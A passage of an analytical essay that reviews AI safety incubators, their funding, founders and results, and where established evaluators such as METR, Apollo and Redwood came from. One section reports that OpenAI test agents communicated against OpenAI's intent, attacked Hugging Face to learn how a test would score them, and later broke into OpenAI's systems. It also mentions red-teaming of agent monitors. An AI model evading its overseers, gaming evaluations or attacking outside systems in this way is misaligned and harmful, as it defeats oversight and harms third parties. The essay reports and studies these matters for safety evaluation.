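The team found it harder to raise money than it had expected. Funders had higher standards and took longer to decide, and some doubted incubation itself. They asked whether the field needed more projects or better support for existing ones, and whether founders do well with other people's ideas. They also weren't convinced that this team could find excellent founders.

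One plan, dropped before it was tried, was to employ a founder for a year to study a problem and then start an organization. On the application page, Manifund's *The Rethink Priorities Existential Security Team Founder in Residence Hire* (2023), Austin Chen said he knew of no outstanding technology startup that had begun this way. Snodin replied that longtermist projects might be different and that a trial would be more informative than further debate.

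The team also found fewer suitable founders than it had hoped. Many of the AI projects it considered needed founders who already knew the field, had good contacts in it, and cared enough about the risks to avoid making them worse. Experience with ordinary startups was less useful, because few of the projects had a product to sell.

But the team ran only one full search for founders, and the job offered little security. Rethink Priorities (2023) advertised $4,500–6,500 a month for full-time work during a pilot, after which the founders would have to raise their own salaries. Snodin accepts that this may have put off the most experienced candidates. The search is therefore evidence that few suitable people wanted a short, insecure job, but it doesn't establish that few existed.

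Finally, many ideas didn't need a new organization. If the best next step was a new research agenda, it often made more sense to persuade an existing group to take it up. A commenter on Snodin's reflections agreed, because an established group already has the staff, contacts and reputation that a new one would have to build. The team also found that at least one area was much more crowded than it had seemed. In both cases, p₀q₀ is high.

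Rethink Priorities had more results from a simpler service, fiscal sponsorship, in which a sponsor lets a project use its legal and tax status and often handles payroll, accounts and hiring. In 2023 it sponsored Apollo Research and Epoch, which studies trends in AI. Apollo's chief operating officer said this had let the organization launch far more quickly, in a testimonial that Rethink Priorities published to attract more clients. Neither group needed the sponsor to supply an idea or a founder, so this doesn't show that sponsorship creates organizations, though it may have saved able founders a lot of time.

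### Which obstacles could pass

| | Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project | Data company | Existential Security Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | April 2020 to May 2021 | April to summer 2022 | April to December 2023 |
| Staff time on incubation | About 2 years | None, as participants ran it | About 2.5 years |
| Started from | Founders, later ideas | One idea | About 300 ideas |
| Money for new projects | Available | Available | Scarce |
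| Result | One person funded for six months | No organization | One policy careers project |

None of these attempts produced a technical AI safety organization. This is weak evidence about what a specialist incubator could do, because neither staffed programme focused on technical groups. Even if both had, with an expected rate of one such organization per three staff-years, the chance of producing none in 4.5 staff-years would still have been about 22%.

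A shortage of funding helps explain why Rethink Priorities stopped, but not why the earlier attempts produced so little. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project had access to another $200,000 for founders and left most of it unused. Snodin expected funding for AI risk projects to improve within one or two years, but more donations would not by themselves resolve funders' doubts about incubation. Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities General Support 2024* (2024) records a $2.1 million grant that covered Existential Security among other research programmes, so Rethink Priorities could still raise money for other kinds of work.

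The lack of founders may last longer. It takes years to become good at AI safety research and years to learn to run an organization, so few people have done both. The organizers of the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project saw no particular reason to expect the shortage to end soon, and Rethink Priorities reported a similar problem two years later. However, the two reports are not fully independent, because both programmes searched mainly among effective altruists and got suggestions from 80,000 Hours. Snodin writes that his team made no serious effort to recruit ordinary entrepreneurs.

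Counting only people with both kinds of experience may also exaggerate the shortage, since two co-founders can have one kind each. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project barely tested this kind of pairing, because only four of its fellows formed pairs. Its organizers wanted future programmes to do more matching. The data company didn't test it either, because both founders were recent graduates with little research experience.

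All three attempts suffered from weak ideas, including the one that started from a prize-winning suggestion. Dropping most ideas isn't necessarily a bad sign. Flagship Pioneering does the same, but only after its scientists have examined them. Most people at the longtermist incubators were generalists, who relied on other people's suggestions and struggled to judge them. A programme run by different people could avoid this problem.

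The organizers of both staffed programmes concluded that anyone who incubates AI risk projects should know the field well and have experience starting organizations. They hadn't tested this advice, and it is hard to follow because the incubator would have to hire the same rare people it wants as founders.

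## The record of AI safety incubators since 2024

Programmes that tried to incubate AI risk projects before 2024 covered far more than technical work. A few newer programmes specialize in AI safety, and Catalyze Impact seems to have published the most about its results. Its pilot ran from November 2024 to February 2025 and introduced 11 organizations, though not all were new.

### Catalyze Impact's pilot

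Catalyze Impact originally planned a three-month programme for up to 20 people, with two months in London, costing $635,000. By about June 2024, it had raised roughly $130,000 and was preparing an adjusted version, which ended up with one month in London. According to *AI safety incubation program applications open*, Catalyze sought people who had an early plan for an AI safety research organization or were willing to join someone who had one. Participants tested their partnerships online before the London month.

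More than 200 people applied to Catalyze's incubation program, which produced 11 organizations. When Catalyze introduced them, eight fitted a broad definition of a technical AI safety organization. Of the other three, More Light protects people who report wrongdoing at AI companies, and the AI Leadership Collective planned fellowships for those companies' employees. The third, Netholabs, records brain activity in mice in the hope of one day simulating a whole brain, and this work is only indirectly connected to AI safety.

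Some of the 11 organizations would clearly have existed anyway. The founder of TamperSec, which makes protective enclosures for AI hardware, had worked on it full-time since September 2024 with help from two other programmes. Netholabs was already planning its third animal research facility. For these two, Catalyze worked more like an accelerator than an incubator.

Catalyze puts a lot of effort into matching co-founders, but seven of the 11 organizations listed only one founder at the end. It originally aimed for three in five participants to find a co-founder through the programme and still be working with that person four months later. Catalyze doesn't appear to have reported whether the pilot met this target.

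### Why satisfaction ratings are weak evidence

Participants in Catalyze Impact's programme estimated that it had sped up their founding by about 11 months on average. Catalyze Impact later wrote in a job advertisement that the programme had either enabled an organization's founding or accelerated it by an average of 11 months. The later wording also covers founders who would never have started without the programme, whose benefit can't be expressed as a number of months.

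A single answer can also greatly change an average of 11. If ten founders said the benefit was six months and one said five years, the average would be about 11 months.

After the online phase, 66% of Catalyze's participants rated their time in the programme at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. After the London phase, 85% did. The London month may have been better, but less satisfied participants may also have left before the second survey. Suppose 18 people finished the online phase and 12 of them (67%) gave it a high rating. If four of the other six then left, 12 of the remaining 14 (86%) would give a high rating without anyone changing their mind.

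The larger problem is that participants can't observe what would have happened without the programme. Several of the founders Catalyze highlights had already been through MATS, so they had research training and useful contacts before they arrived. They might have found mentors and donors by themselves within a few months, or not at all. People who have just spent months on a programme may also be inclined to think well of it. In the accountability trial at Start-Up Chile, founders' preferences were the opposite of what seemed to help them.

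Ronak Mehta, a computer scientist in the pilot, gave Catalyze one of its warmest testimonials, saying he couldn't imagine how his organization, Coordinal Research, would exist without the programme. If he is right, that is good evidence that the programme helped him found it. But Coordinal stopped work in 2026, and Mehta then wondered whether he would have done better with independent funding and no organization. Both statements can be sincere, since Catalyze may have helped him start an organization that he later doubted he should have started.

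### What became of the 11 organizations

Nobody appears to have published a follow-up of the whole cohort. The table combines what the organizations wanted at the end of the programme with later information from Catalyze and the founders. Sums raised are minimums. "Unknown" means that we found no public figure or later report, so the organization may still be operating.

| Organization | Purpose | Money sought | Known money raised | Latest known status | Output and users |
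|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luthien | Tools for supervising AI agents | $500,000 | About $200,000 | Operating in April 2026, now as a company | A tool shown at a hackathon; regular users unknown |
| Wiser Human | Research on safeguards for AI agents | $400,000 | $15,000 | Operating in late 2025 | A paper and public code; use by others unknown |
| Lyra Research | Automating safety research | $100,000 | $125,000, as part of Coordinal | Merged into Coordinal, which is dormant | Software and benchmark results; no known users |
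| Jacques Thibodeau's unnamed company | Automating safety research | $400,000 | The same $125,000 | Merged into Coordinal, which he left in October 2025 | As above |
| Netholabs | Recording and simulating brains | Not stated | Unknown | Changed purpose, now building general AI | Unknown |
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for AI companies' staff | $264,000 | Some seed funding, sum unknown | Changed purpose, to communications | Unknown |
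| TamperSec | Protecting AI hardware from tampering | Up to $2 million | Unknown | Hiring in early 2025, then unknown | Two prototypes; users unknown |
| Anchor Research | Testing AI agents over days or weeks | $50,000–200,000 | Unknown | Unknown | An early testing framework |
| Aintelope | Testing safety mechanisms inspired by biology | $475,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Live Theory | New methods for safety research | $100,000–500,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
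| More Light | Protecting whistleblowers | About $700,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

At most nine of the 11 are still operating independently, because two merged into an organization that has since stopped. The number could be much lower, since the fate of five is unknown and the latest news of some others is a year old. Any survival rate for this cohort would therefore depend mostly on how one counts the organizations whose current status is unclear.

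Before the pilot, Catalyze aimed for at least 30% of its organizations, or four in a cohort of 11, to raise over $1 million each within a year. The largest sum on record is Luthien's, at about $200,000, although TamperSec or Netholabs may have raised more. Together, Luthien, Wiser Human and the two projects that became Coordinal are known to have raised about $340,000, roughly a quarter of the $1.4 million they sought.

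Luthien has the clearest record of progress. Its founder, Jai Dhyani, is a former Meta engineer who wanted to turn existing research on supervising AI agents into usable software. He got $150,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and $30,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the rest of his funding came from individuals. Catalyze says nearly $190,000 came from its own circle of donors, evidently counting much of the same money. Luthien later gained a second founder and presented its software to participants in a 2026 hackathon, according to Apart Research's *HackTalk*. Participants could build on the software, which is a step towards outside use, but this doesn't show that anyone kept using it.

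Wiser Human's *Expression of Interest* traces the organization to the London programme in January 2025. For its first project, Wiser Human ran 60,000 tests of safeguards, released its code and posted a paper. Catalyze had also hoped for four papers at leading machine-learning conferences within two years, a period that ends in early 2027. Francesca Gomez, one of Wiser Human's two founders, also led a research team for another programme in winter 2026. The team's paper, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Schwab, Gomez and colleagues), is about governance, so she wasn't working only on Wiser Human's technical research.

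Two other organizations changed direction. Cecilia Callas of the AI Leadership Collective wrote that she and her co-founder had got seed funding for a communications project within a few months of the programme. This could be the kind of quick change that accelerators encourage, though communications isn't technical work.

The change at Netholabs is more worrying. In early 2025 its stated aim was to preserve and enhance human agency. A later copy of its website describes Netholabs as a company "building general intelligence at biological efficiency". When Catalyze listed its programme's risks in 2023, it thought it was unlikely to accidentally launch an organization that sped up AI capabilities more than safety, but Netholabs may be one. However, a sentence written to attract investors and staff is poor evidence of what a laboratory does each day, and brain recordings may still prove useful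 for safety.

Catalyze planned to run several programmes a year from 2026, each aimed at a particular gap in the field, and to move its base towards the San Francisco Bay Area. It doesn't appear to have published results from any later cohort, so it's not yet known whether the pilot was typical.

### Coordinal Research from start to finish

Mehta finished MATS in autumn 2024, left his job as a machine-learning engineer and joined Catalyze's pilot. He wanted to build a platform where a researcher would describe an AI safety experiment and AI agents would write the code, run it and report the results. He reasoned that AI was going to speed up research anyway, so it would help if safety research sped up first.

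According to his post-mortem for Coordinal Research, Mehta and his co-founder from the programme separated in late January 2025. He then began working with Thibodeau, another participant with almost the same idea. They spent much of the next six months applying for grants and building demonstrations, but none of the applications succeeded.

In April 2025, an investor who had turned Coordinal down at Catalyze's pitch event reconsidered, after a contact from a shared office reintroduced them and Mehta spent three hours writing an email to make the case. Coordinal raised $125,000 from the investor and some smaller contributors in exchange for a right to future shares. Catalyze counts $110,000 of Coordinal's funding as coming through its donor circle. Its event did introduce the investor to Coordinal, but the later reintroduction and Mehta's email deserve some of the credit.

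Coordinal became a for-profit company, partly because grants were slow to arrive. In September it joined another accelerator, 50/50. Mehta and Thibodeau stopped working together in October. Mehta worked with a third partner, Leo, from November until late January 2026.

Mehta then made a last attempt, alone, to finish the platform and show that it worked. To show this, he used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks from METR. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. In a month, using about $30,000 of computing, he raised his system's average score from 0.547 to 1.624 without changing the underlying AI model.

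This was a strong result, but the system scored well above the reference solution on only three of the seven tasks, and those high scores pulled up the average. Mehta also improved the system by running it on the same seven tasks, about 17 times in full, so it would probably do less well on new ones. He checked for cheating, and by the end six of the seven tasks reliably gave genuine results.

The platform did worse. A friend Mehta showed it to in February couldn't work out how to use it. Mehta had built it for himself and shown it to almost nobody. He decided to stop unless someone funded the work, and sent Coefficient Giving a one-year budget of $1 million, mainly for engineers and computing. Coefficient Giving declined in April, citing too little research experience, and Coordinal is now dormant.

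Mehta blames himself as well as his funders, which makes his account more believable than most explanations of why a project closed. He did three jobs at once, kept adding features, and waited too long to produce results that outsiders could judge. He also thinks he should have ended both later partnerships sooner, or worked alone from the start. He suspects that the usual advice to find a co-founder exists partly to protect investors.

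Three partnerships ended in about a year, and each of the last two required legal agreements about ownership. This shows how disruptive co-founder matching can be, though one founder's experience can't show that it is a mistake. Coordinal had also been through two programmes by the time Mehta discovered that his product confused people. Early contact with users is one of the most common lessons accelerators teach, and either programme could have insisted on it.

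### Small grants and faster competitors

Mehta thinks that a grant too small for the work may do more harm than good, because it keeps a founder trying without providing enough to succeed. If this is generally true, it would matter to any AI safety incubator. More than half of his $125,000 grant went on computing and contractors, and the rest couldn't pay two Bay Area salaries for more than six months. Before the grant arrived, he spent about $5,000 a month of his own money while waiting up to six months for answers from funders.

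EA Funds, which makes grants to charitable projects, takes nearly the opposite view in announcing its new fund for work on advanced AI. It argues that how many people try to found something depends partly on how costly it is to try, and that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens.

Both views can be right, because the $125,000 Coordinal had raised was too little to build a company but enough to test the idea behind it. The benchmark experiment cost about $30,000, and Mehta says he should have run it six to ten months earlier instead of working on the platform. The US Energy Department's first grants to young firms were only slightly larger, at $150,000. They paid for a technical test and helped the firms raise money.

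An early test might not have saved Coordinal, since Coefficient Giving's stated objection was to the team's experience. But it would have given Mehta an answer in mid-2025, when he could have stopped or changed his plans after much less unpaid work. He values his time at close to $1 million a year at industry rates. Even at half that, his unpaid work was worth more than all the money Coordinal raised. This is a large w in the formula from the first section, and a small amount of funding increases w when it encourages someone to carry on for another year.

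The second lesson is that AI developers will build most safety tools anyway, and sooner than a small outside group can. Mehta says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overtook his early agent software. He had also written a program to manage several agents at once, which is now more or less a standard feature of Claude Code. Other companies have released oversight tools like his, and newer AI models matched or beat his benchmark scores soon after he achieved them.

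These examples are convincing for the kind of tool Coordinal was making. ARIA gave a similar reason for cancelling its planned safety organization, and as a funder it had no failure of its own to explain. But Mehta's tools were useful to anyone who writes software, so Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to build them. It has less reason to build a tool that exposes its own models' faults to the public.

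The effect of competition is also hard to judge in this case because Coordinal never had regular users who could have left for a competitor. A team that had tested a simple version with ten researchers in early 2025 might have learned what they needed beyond Claude Code, or that Claude Code was enough.

Mehta didn't give funders numerical estimates of how much his work would reduce the risk from AI because he thought such numbers were meaningless, but he came to regret leaving them out. One reader replied that this was a good reason to omit them and hoped he wouldn't change his mind. If funders reward estimates that nobody can check, incubators will tend to teach founders to produce them.

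### Seldon Lab and the 50/50 accelerator

Seldon Lab runs a for-profit accelerator in San Francisco for companies that work on AI security and on checking AI systems. Its founders are Finn Metz, who has a background in venture capital, and Esben Kran of Apart Research. The accelerator invests in the companies, helps them choose problems and find customers, and introduces them to investors.

Seldon Lab's first batch included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs. Seldon says the batch raised over $10 million in total and won contracts with xAI and Anthropic. The contracts are better evidence of useful work than the funding is, because they show that customers who could use the work chose to pay for it. But they don't show that the work made AI safer, and Seldon doesn't explain what xAI and Anthropic bought.

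When Seldon sought money for its second batch, Charbel-Raphael Segerie asked in the comments what its counterfactual impact had been. Few incubators have had to answer this question in public. Kran replied that Seldon had:

- brought about at least $565,000 of direct investment that the companies would not otherwise have received
- made Workshop Labs' funding round succeed, by that company's own account
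- helped the companies become public benefit corporations
- kept out an investor who, Kran guessed, might have had a 40% chance of wrecking one company's mission within two years.

The $565,000 is under 6% of the $10 million. Workshop Labs' round would raise that share, but Kran didn't say how large it was. He also acknowledged that Seldon had done less to change the companies' strategies, because their founders had strong and usually good opinions. His answer suggests that much of the $10 million reflects Seldon's choice of companies. Blocking the investor could matter more than all of the money, but nobody can verify whether it prevented any harm.

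Seldon Lab's second batch of six teams ran from January to April 2026, with a pitch day on 16 April. Seldon Lab doesn't appear to have published what the teams raised or sold afterwards, so the two batches can't yet be compared.

Luthien, one of the six, changed from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation because Seldon accepts only for-profit companies. The founders also wanted to move faster than grants allowed, and were still waiting for the IRS to approve their nonprofit status. They gave their own shares seven times the normal votes, and their charter lets an outside body appoint a director to guard the company's mission. They have put off filling that seat and set no deadline.

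Luthien's change of legal form shows that an accelerator can deeply influence an organization before teaching it anything. The change may have been a good decision for Luthien, but founders who need a place or an investment can't choose their legal form entirely on its merits.

Adding up the successes that different programmes report may count the same organization more than once. Catalyze and Seldon can both count Luthien as a graduate, Seldon and Y Combinator can both count Andon Labs, and at least three programmes can count TamperSec.

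In September 2025, Coordinal joined 50/50, an accelerator with a group of AI safety startups. Mehta's account of how the startups fared seems to be the only one published. He writes that everyone in the group found that investors mainly wanted security middleware, which is software that sits between an AI model and the people or programs that use it. Founders could give up much of their original safety aim for strong funding, or rely on grants until they had a product people wanted.

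This account supports the worry that investors steer safety companies towards whatever sells. However, it comes from a founder who had just failed to raise money, and 50/50 has no published list of results to compare it with. Middleware can also make AI safer if customers use it.

### A year's salary or a two-week sprint

GovAI, which researches how to govern advanced AI, offers founders far more time. Its *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) advertises a one-year job for someone who wants to start an organization in AI governance or safety. The founder gets a salary, about $150,000 of seed funding from GovAI's partners, regular criticism from its researchers, introductions to funders, and help with payroll and accounts, and GovAI takes no ownership of the new organization.

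In Washington the salary is usually $80,000–180,000, so each founder costs roughly $230,000–330,000 before counting the staff's time. Catalyze's original budget was $635,000 for 20 people, or about $32,000 each. GovAI's model would have to produce seven to ten times as much value per founder to be equally cost-effective. That is possible if the extra money attracts people with good jobs who would never consider a three-month programme with a small stipend. Rethink Priorities thought low pay and insecurity might have put off the most experienced candidates in its 2023 search for founders.

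The job would also have solved several of Mehta's problems. He concluded that he needed six to twelve months without fundraising, and GovAI provides twelve. GovAI also accepts a deliberate decision not to launch, so a founder whose idea proves weak has less reason to hide it. But a year of secure salary could also lead a founder to take longer to abandon a bad idea.

GovAI suggests some ideas, including an organization to evaluate AI models less capable than the most advanced ones, because many existing evaluators turn down requests to evaluate them. Most of its other examples are about policy or security, not alignment research. People from its earlier programmes have founded Trajectory Labs, which builds safety evaluations for AI companies, and the Safe AI Forum, which organizes international discussions. Those programmes weren't designed as incubators, and GovAI doesn't say how many of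 their members tried to found something and failed. GovAI published the advertisement in July 2026, so nobody hired through it can have finished the year.

A new co-founding sprint takes the opposite approach. Its organizers got funding in late November 2026 and decided to start a two-week programme in San Francisco about a week later, before they had designed it. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) reports that public announcements brought only five sign-ups in the first two days, three of them spam. Individual emails to suitable people worked much better. The organizers filled 30 places and turned some good applicants away.

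The sprint was due to begin on 3 December, so it has no results yet. keesbrinkmans calls the participants top-quality, but that is an organizer's opinion of people chosen within days. Inviting suitable people may be a sensible way to select founders, because a cohort's quality depends as much on the share of strong applicants as on the judges' skill.

In two weeks, a participant can meet the 29 others and find out which of them they like, but probably can't learn how a partner copes with a failed experiment or a rejected grant. Mehta's partnership with Thibodeau ended after about nine months. The sprint could still be worthwhile if participants treat it as an introduction and test their partnerships afterwards. Its organizers could learn a lot by asking all 30 people a year later whom they are still working with.

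### What 11 cases can prove

Of these programmes, only Catalyze's pilot has a complete list of organizations old enough to judge. None of the 11 has a well-documented case of others using its work to make AI safer. Some may have had that effect without anyone documenting it, and two years is a short time for research to spread.

If one of Catalyze's 11 organizations proves effective, its estimated success rate would be 9%, but because the group is so small, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 41%. An incubator would produce one effective organization in about 45 cohorts of this size, on average, at the low end of that range, and four or five in every cohort at the high end. If none of the 11 proves effective, the true rate could still be as high as 28%.

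The result would also be only weak evidence for a success rate of 10% over one of 20%. Exactly one success in 11 has a 38% chance of happening if the rate is 10%, and a 24% chance if it is 20%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would then give the lower one a probability of about 62%.

A cohort of 11 organizations can rule out extreme claims and would probably reveal a very large programme effect. If half of all incubated organizations became effective, the chance of seeing at most one effective organization in 11 would be 0.6%. If similar teams were known to succeed 10% of the time without help, one cohort would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect that raised the rate to 45%. No study of accelerators gives much reason to expect an effect that large.

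Most funders would be delighted if incubation doubled the share of organizations that become effective from 10% to 20%. But as the first section noted, detecting that increase would take about 200 organizations with incubation and 200 without. Catalyze would need some 18 cohorts the size of its pilot to reach 200. Nobody knows the rate without a programme, but if it were known, about 85 incubated organizations, or eight cohorts, would be enough.

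At three cohorts a year, 18 cohorts would take six years. Pooling their results also assumes that they all went through much the same programme. Catalyze has already planned to change its location, its staff and the kinds of organization it looks for, and AI itself will change what a useful safety organization is. The 2024 programme will therefore no longer exist by the time there are enough cases to measure its success rate.

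Individual cases are more useful for finding out how a programme fails than for estimating how often it succeeds. Coordinal's history shows that a founder can go through two programmes, raise money and get strong technical results without checking whether anyone can use the product. An incubator can fix that in its next cohort, whatever its success rate.

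## Where established AI safety organizations came from

The organizations that AI safety incubators have produced are still too young to show much about incubation. Another approach is to take organizations whose work others already use and find out how they began.

### Three groups whose work others use

A group counts as established here if an AI developer or a government has relied on its tests or adopted its methods. This rule favours evaluators. An alignment group such as Truthful AI may influence other researchers just as much, but that influence is harder to document than a test that a company requested.

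METR passes most easily. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists at least 12 rounds of tests that METR has run since March 2023 with the cooperation of OpenAI or Anthropic, and three on Chinese models that it ran without any company's involvement. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists METR's time-horizon test, which measures the length of tasks an AI model can complete, among the outside assessments of GPT-5. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR also gives technical help to the European AI Office and has released its testing software for others to use, including at least one government unit.

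Apollo Research also passes. OpenAI named it as an outside tester of its o3 model in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, OpenAI included Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage in its July 2026 safety report (system card) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The third group is Redwood Research, whose staff have investigated OpenAI's AI agents and tested the company's monitoring. Transluce and Goodfire also have agreements to work inside OpenAI, but signed them only in November 2026 and have had little time to produce results there.

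| Organization | How it started | Main early help |
|---|---|---|
| METR | As ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC) | ARC hosted it until December 2023 |
| Apollo Research | As a new group, by 2023 | Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor |
| Redwood Research | As a new nonprofit | Coefficient Giving helped it start |

One of the three organizations grew inside a host organization, one used a fiscal sponsor, and one had early backing from a large donor. None came through an AI safety incubator, but all three existed before the specialist incubators opened in 2024, so their origins are not evidence that incubators work badly.

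METR's history is the most useful for anyone designing a programme. When METR announced its split from ARC, it described its time there as an "incubation period" (METR, *Updates*). Unlike a three-month course, that period gave the team time to build a record before it needed its own board, accounts and donors. It published its tests of GPT-4 in March 2023, about nine months before it became independent. Most incubated founders have to find donors before they have a record.

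### Redwood and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how an automated test would score them. OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, work at its offices for a total of six days to study what the agents had done.

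Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and didn't pay them. The investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the fixes OpenAI planned. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, though the investigators say they pointed out any important removals to readers.

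The investigation led to a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its own. This is clear evidence that the outside work was used, because OpenAI learned something about its models from people it didn't employ.

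It is less clear how much credit Redwood deserves as an organization. Press accounts describe it as one of two organizations that OpenAI brought in, but in METR's copy of the report, Wijk and colleagues describe Greenblatt as a Redwood employee contracting with METR. The case may therefore reflect one researcher's expertise more than Redwood's, although Redwood employed him while he worked in the field. A second joint team, made up of one METR employee and one Redwood employee, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. METR published the results in October 2026.

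### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own staff and cannot veto their reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). It can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

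That exception mattered in November, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers which of them depended on missing evidence, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

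Readers of a redacted report can't check its reasoning, so they have to trust the evaluator. METR had spent more than three years earning that trust. A new organization with the same access and redactions would persuade far fewer people, even if its work were just as good.

OpenAI chose four groups and introduced them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from the groups' own announcements and from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

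| Group | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, then two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | METR sets its own priorities within an agreed scope |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks, with nothing published about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
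| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

All four groups have less freedom than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. In September he said that evaluators would get "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to what Altman described.

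The limits on talking to staff may do the most harm. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any serious conversation, so an employee with concerns might well keep quiet. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four can read the company's internal chat, where staff discuss problems with one another. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

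The agreements also contain some protections. Transluce takes no payment, will publish which access requests OpenAI refused, and will send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work essential to the deal. These rights let outsiders see how much an evaluator could not examine, which is better than a report that finds no problems but doesn't list what went unexamined.

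Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work for OpenAI, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An incubator that counted large acquisitions as successes would have counted this sale as one, even though the field would have lost an independent group.

These agreements are good evidence that developers value the groups' work, but weaker evidence that the work has made AI safer, because most of the projects have barely begun. The agreements may also make it harder for new groups to get access. Every evaluator a company lets in needs supervision, secure equipment and staff time, so companies will probably prefer the groups they already know.

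### The danger of studying only successes

We can't tell from three successful groups which way of starting works best. Suppose 40 groups start inside host organizations and four become established, while five start in an incubator and one becomes established. A list of established groups would then include four from hosts and one from an incubator, even though the incubator's success rate was twice as high (20% against 10%).

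Calculating each route's actual success rate would require a list of every group that tried it, including those that closed quietly, and nobody appears to have kept one. Such a list would be useful because failed groups can resemble successful ones. Coordinal had a founder with research training, early funding and strong benchmark results, but it is now dormant. Netholabs, another recorded failure, still exists but has turned to building general AI. Any trait these groups share with METR or Redwood can't by itself explain why those two did well.

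Differences in age also make these organizations hard to compare. METR had been independent for almost three years when Anthropic gave it employee-like access, while the organizations from Catalyze's pilot were less than two years old at the end of 2026. METR had tested several frontier models by that age, but it had started with ARC's support and when few other groups did such tests.

### Fellows who became founders

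Some research fellows later start organizations. Fellowship records could give a better measure of founding rates than lists of famous groups, because they cover everyone who took part. However, none of the three large programmes has published a complete count of founders.

Apart Research runs weekend hackathons and offers the best participants further support, ending in a fellowship of four to six months. By November 2025 it had hosted more than 5,000 hackathon participants and 105 fellows. Apart named two founders among its successes. Cameron Tice started Geodesic Research, which studies the written reasoning that AI models produce, and Zainab Ali Majid started Asymmetric Security after a fellowship. Apart chose both as case studies, so there may be other founders. The later totals in Apart's *About* include participants, projects and publications but not founders.

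Apart reports costs of $5,000 per fellow and $12,500 per hackathon, excluding free computing from its partners. At those rates, 105 fellows and the 45 hackathons it had run would cost about $1.1 million, or roughly $550,000 per named founder if founders were the only benefit. But Apart also reports 22 peer-reviewed papers by its fellows and 30 placements at other organizations, so a donor who values those would attribute less of the cost to the founders.

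GovAI accepts more than 100 people a year for its full-time fellowship from nearly 20,000 applications. It says alumni of its programmes founded two organizations, but with such a low acceptance rate, this could be due more to whom GovAI selected than to what it taught them.

MATS mentors estimated that 16% of one group of scholars could found an organization, which is the closest available figure to a count of those who did. Several founders in Catalyze's pilot had been through MATS first, so a fellowship and an incubator may work best in sequence, with the fellowship providing research experience and references and the incubator helping with partners and money.

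All three programmes could answer the basic question with a simple survey asking every former fellow, two years after the fellowship, whether they had tried to start an organization and what became of it. This would not show what the fellowship caused, but it would give incubators a benchmark. If 5% of fellows founded a lasting organization with no further help, an incubator that recruited among them would have to do clearly better than that.

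### What else the money could buy

The published costs of different approaches vary enormously, partly because they pay for different things.

| Approach | Example | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expand an existing group | One of METR's main areas of work | About $5 million for 2026 |
| Make a large grant to a proven team | Redwood Research | $36 million |
| Employ a founder inside a host | GovAI's one-year job | Roughly $230,000–330,000 per founder |
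| Run an incubator | Catalyze's original plan | About $32,000 per participant |
| Run a research fellowship | Apart Research | About $5,000 per fellow |

Expanding an existing group is expensive but quick. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists regular assessments of the AI industry as a new area of work, and by February 2026 METR had started its pilot with four AI companies. A new evaluator would have needed much longer to persuade four competitors to give it access to their internal models.

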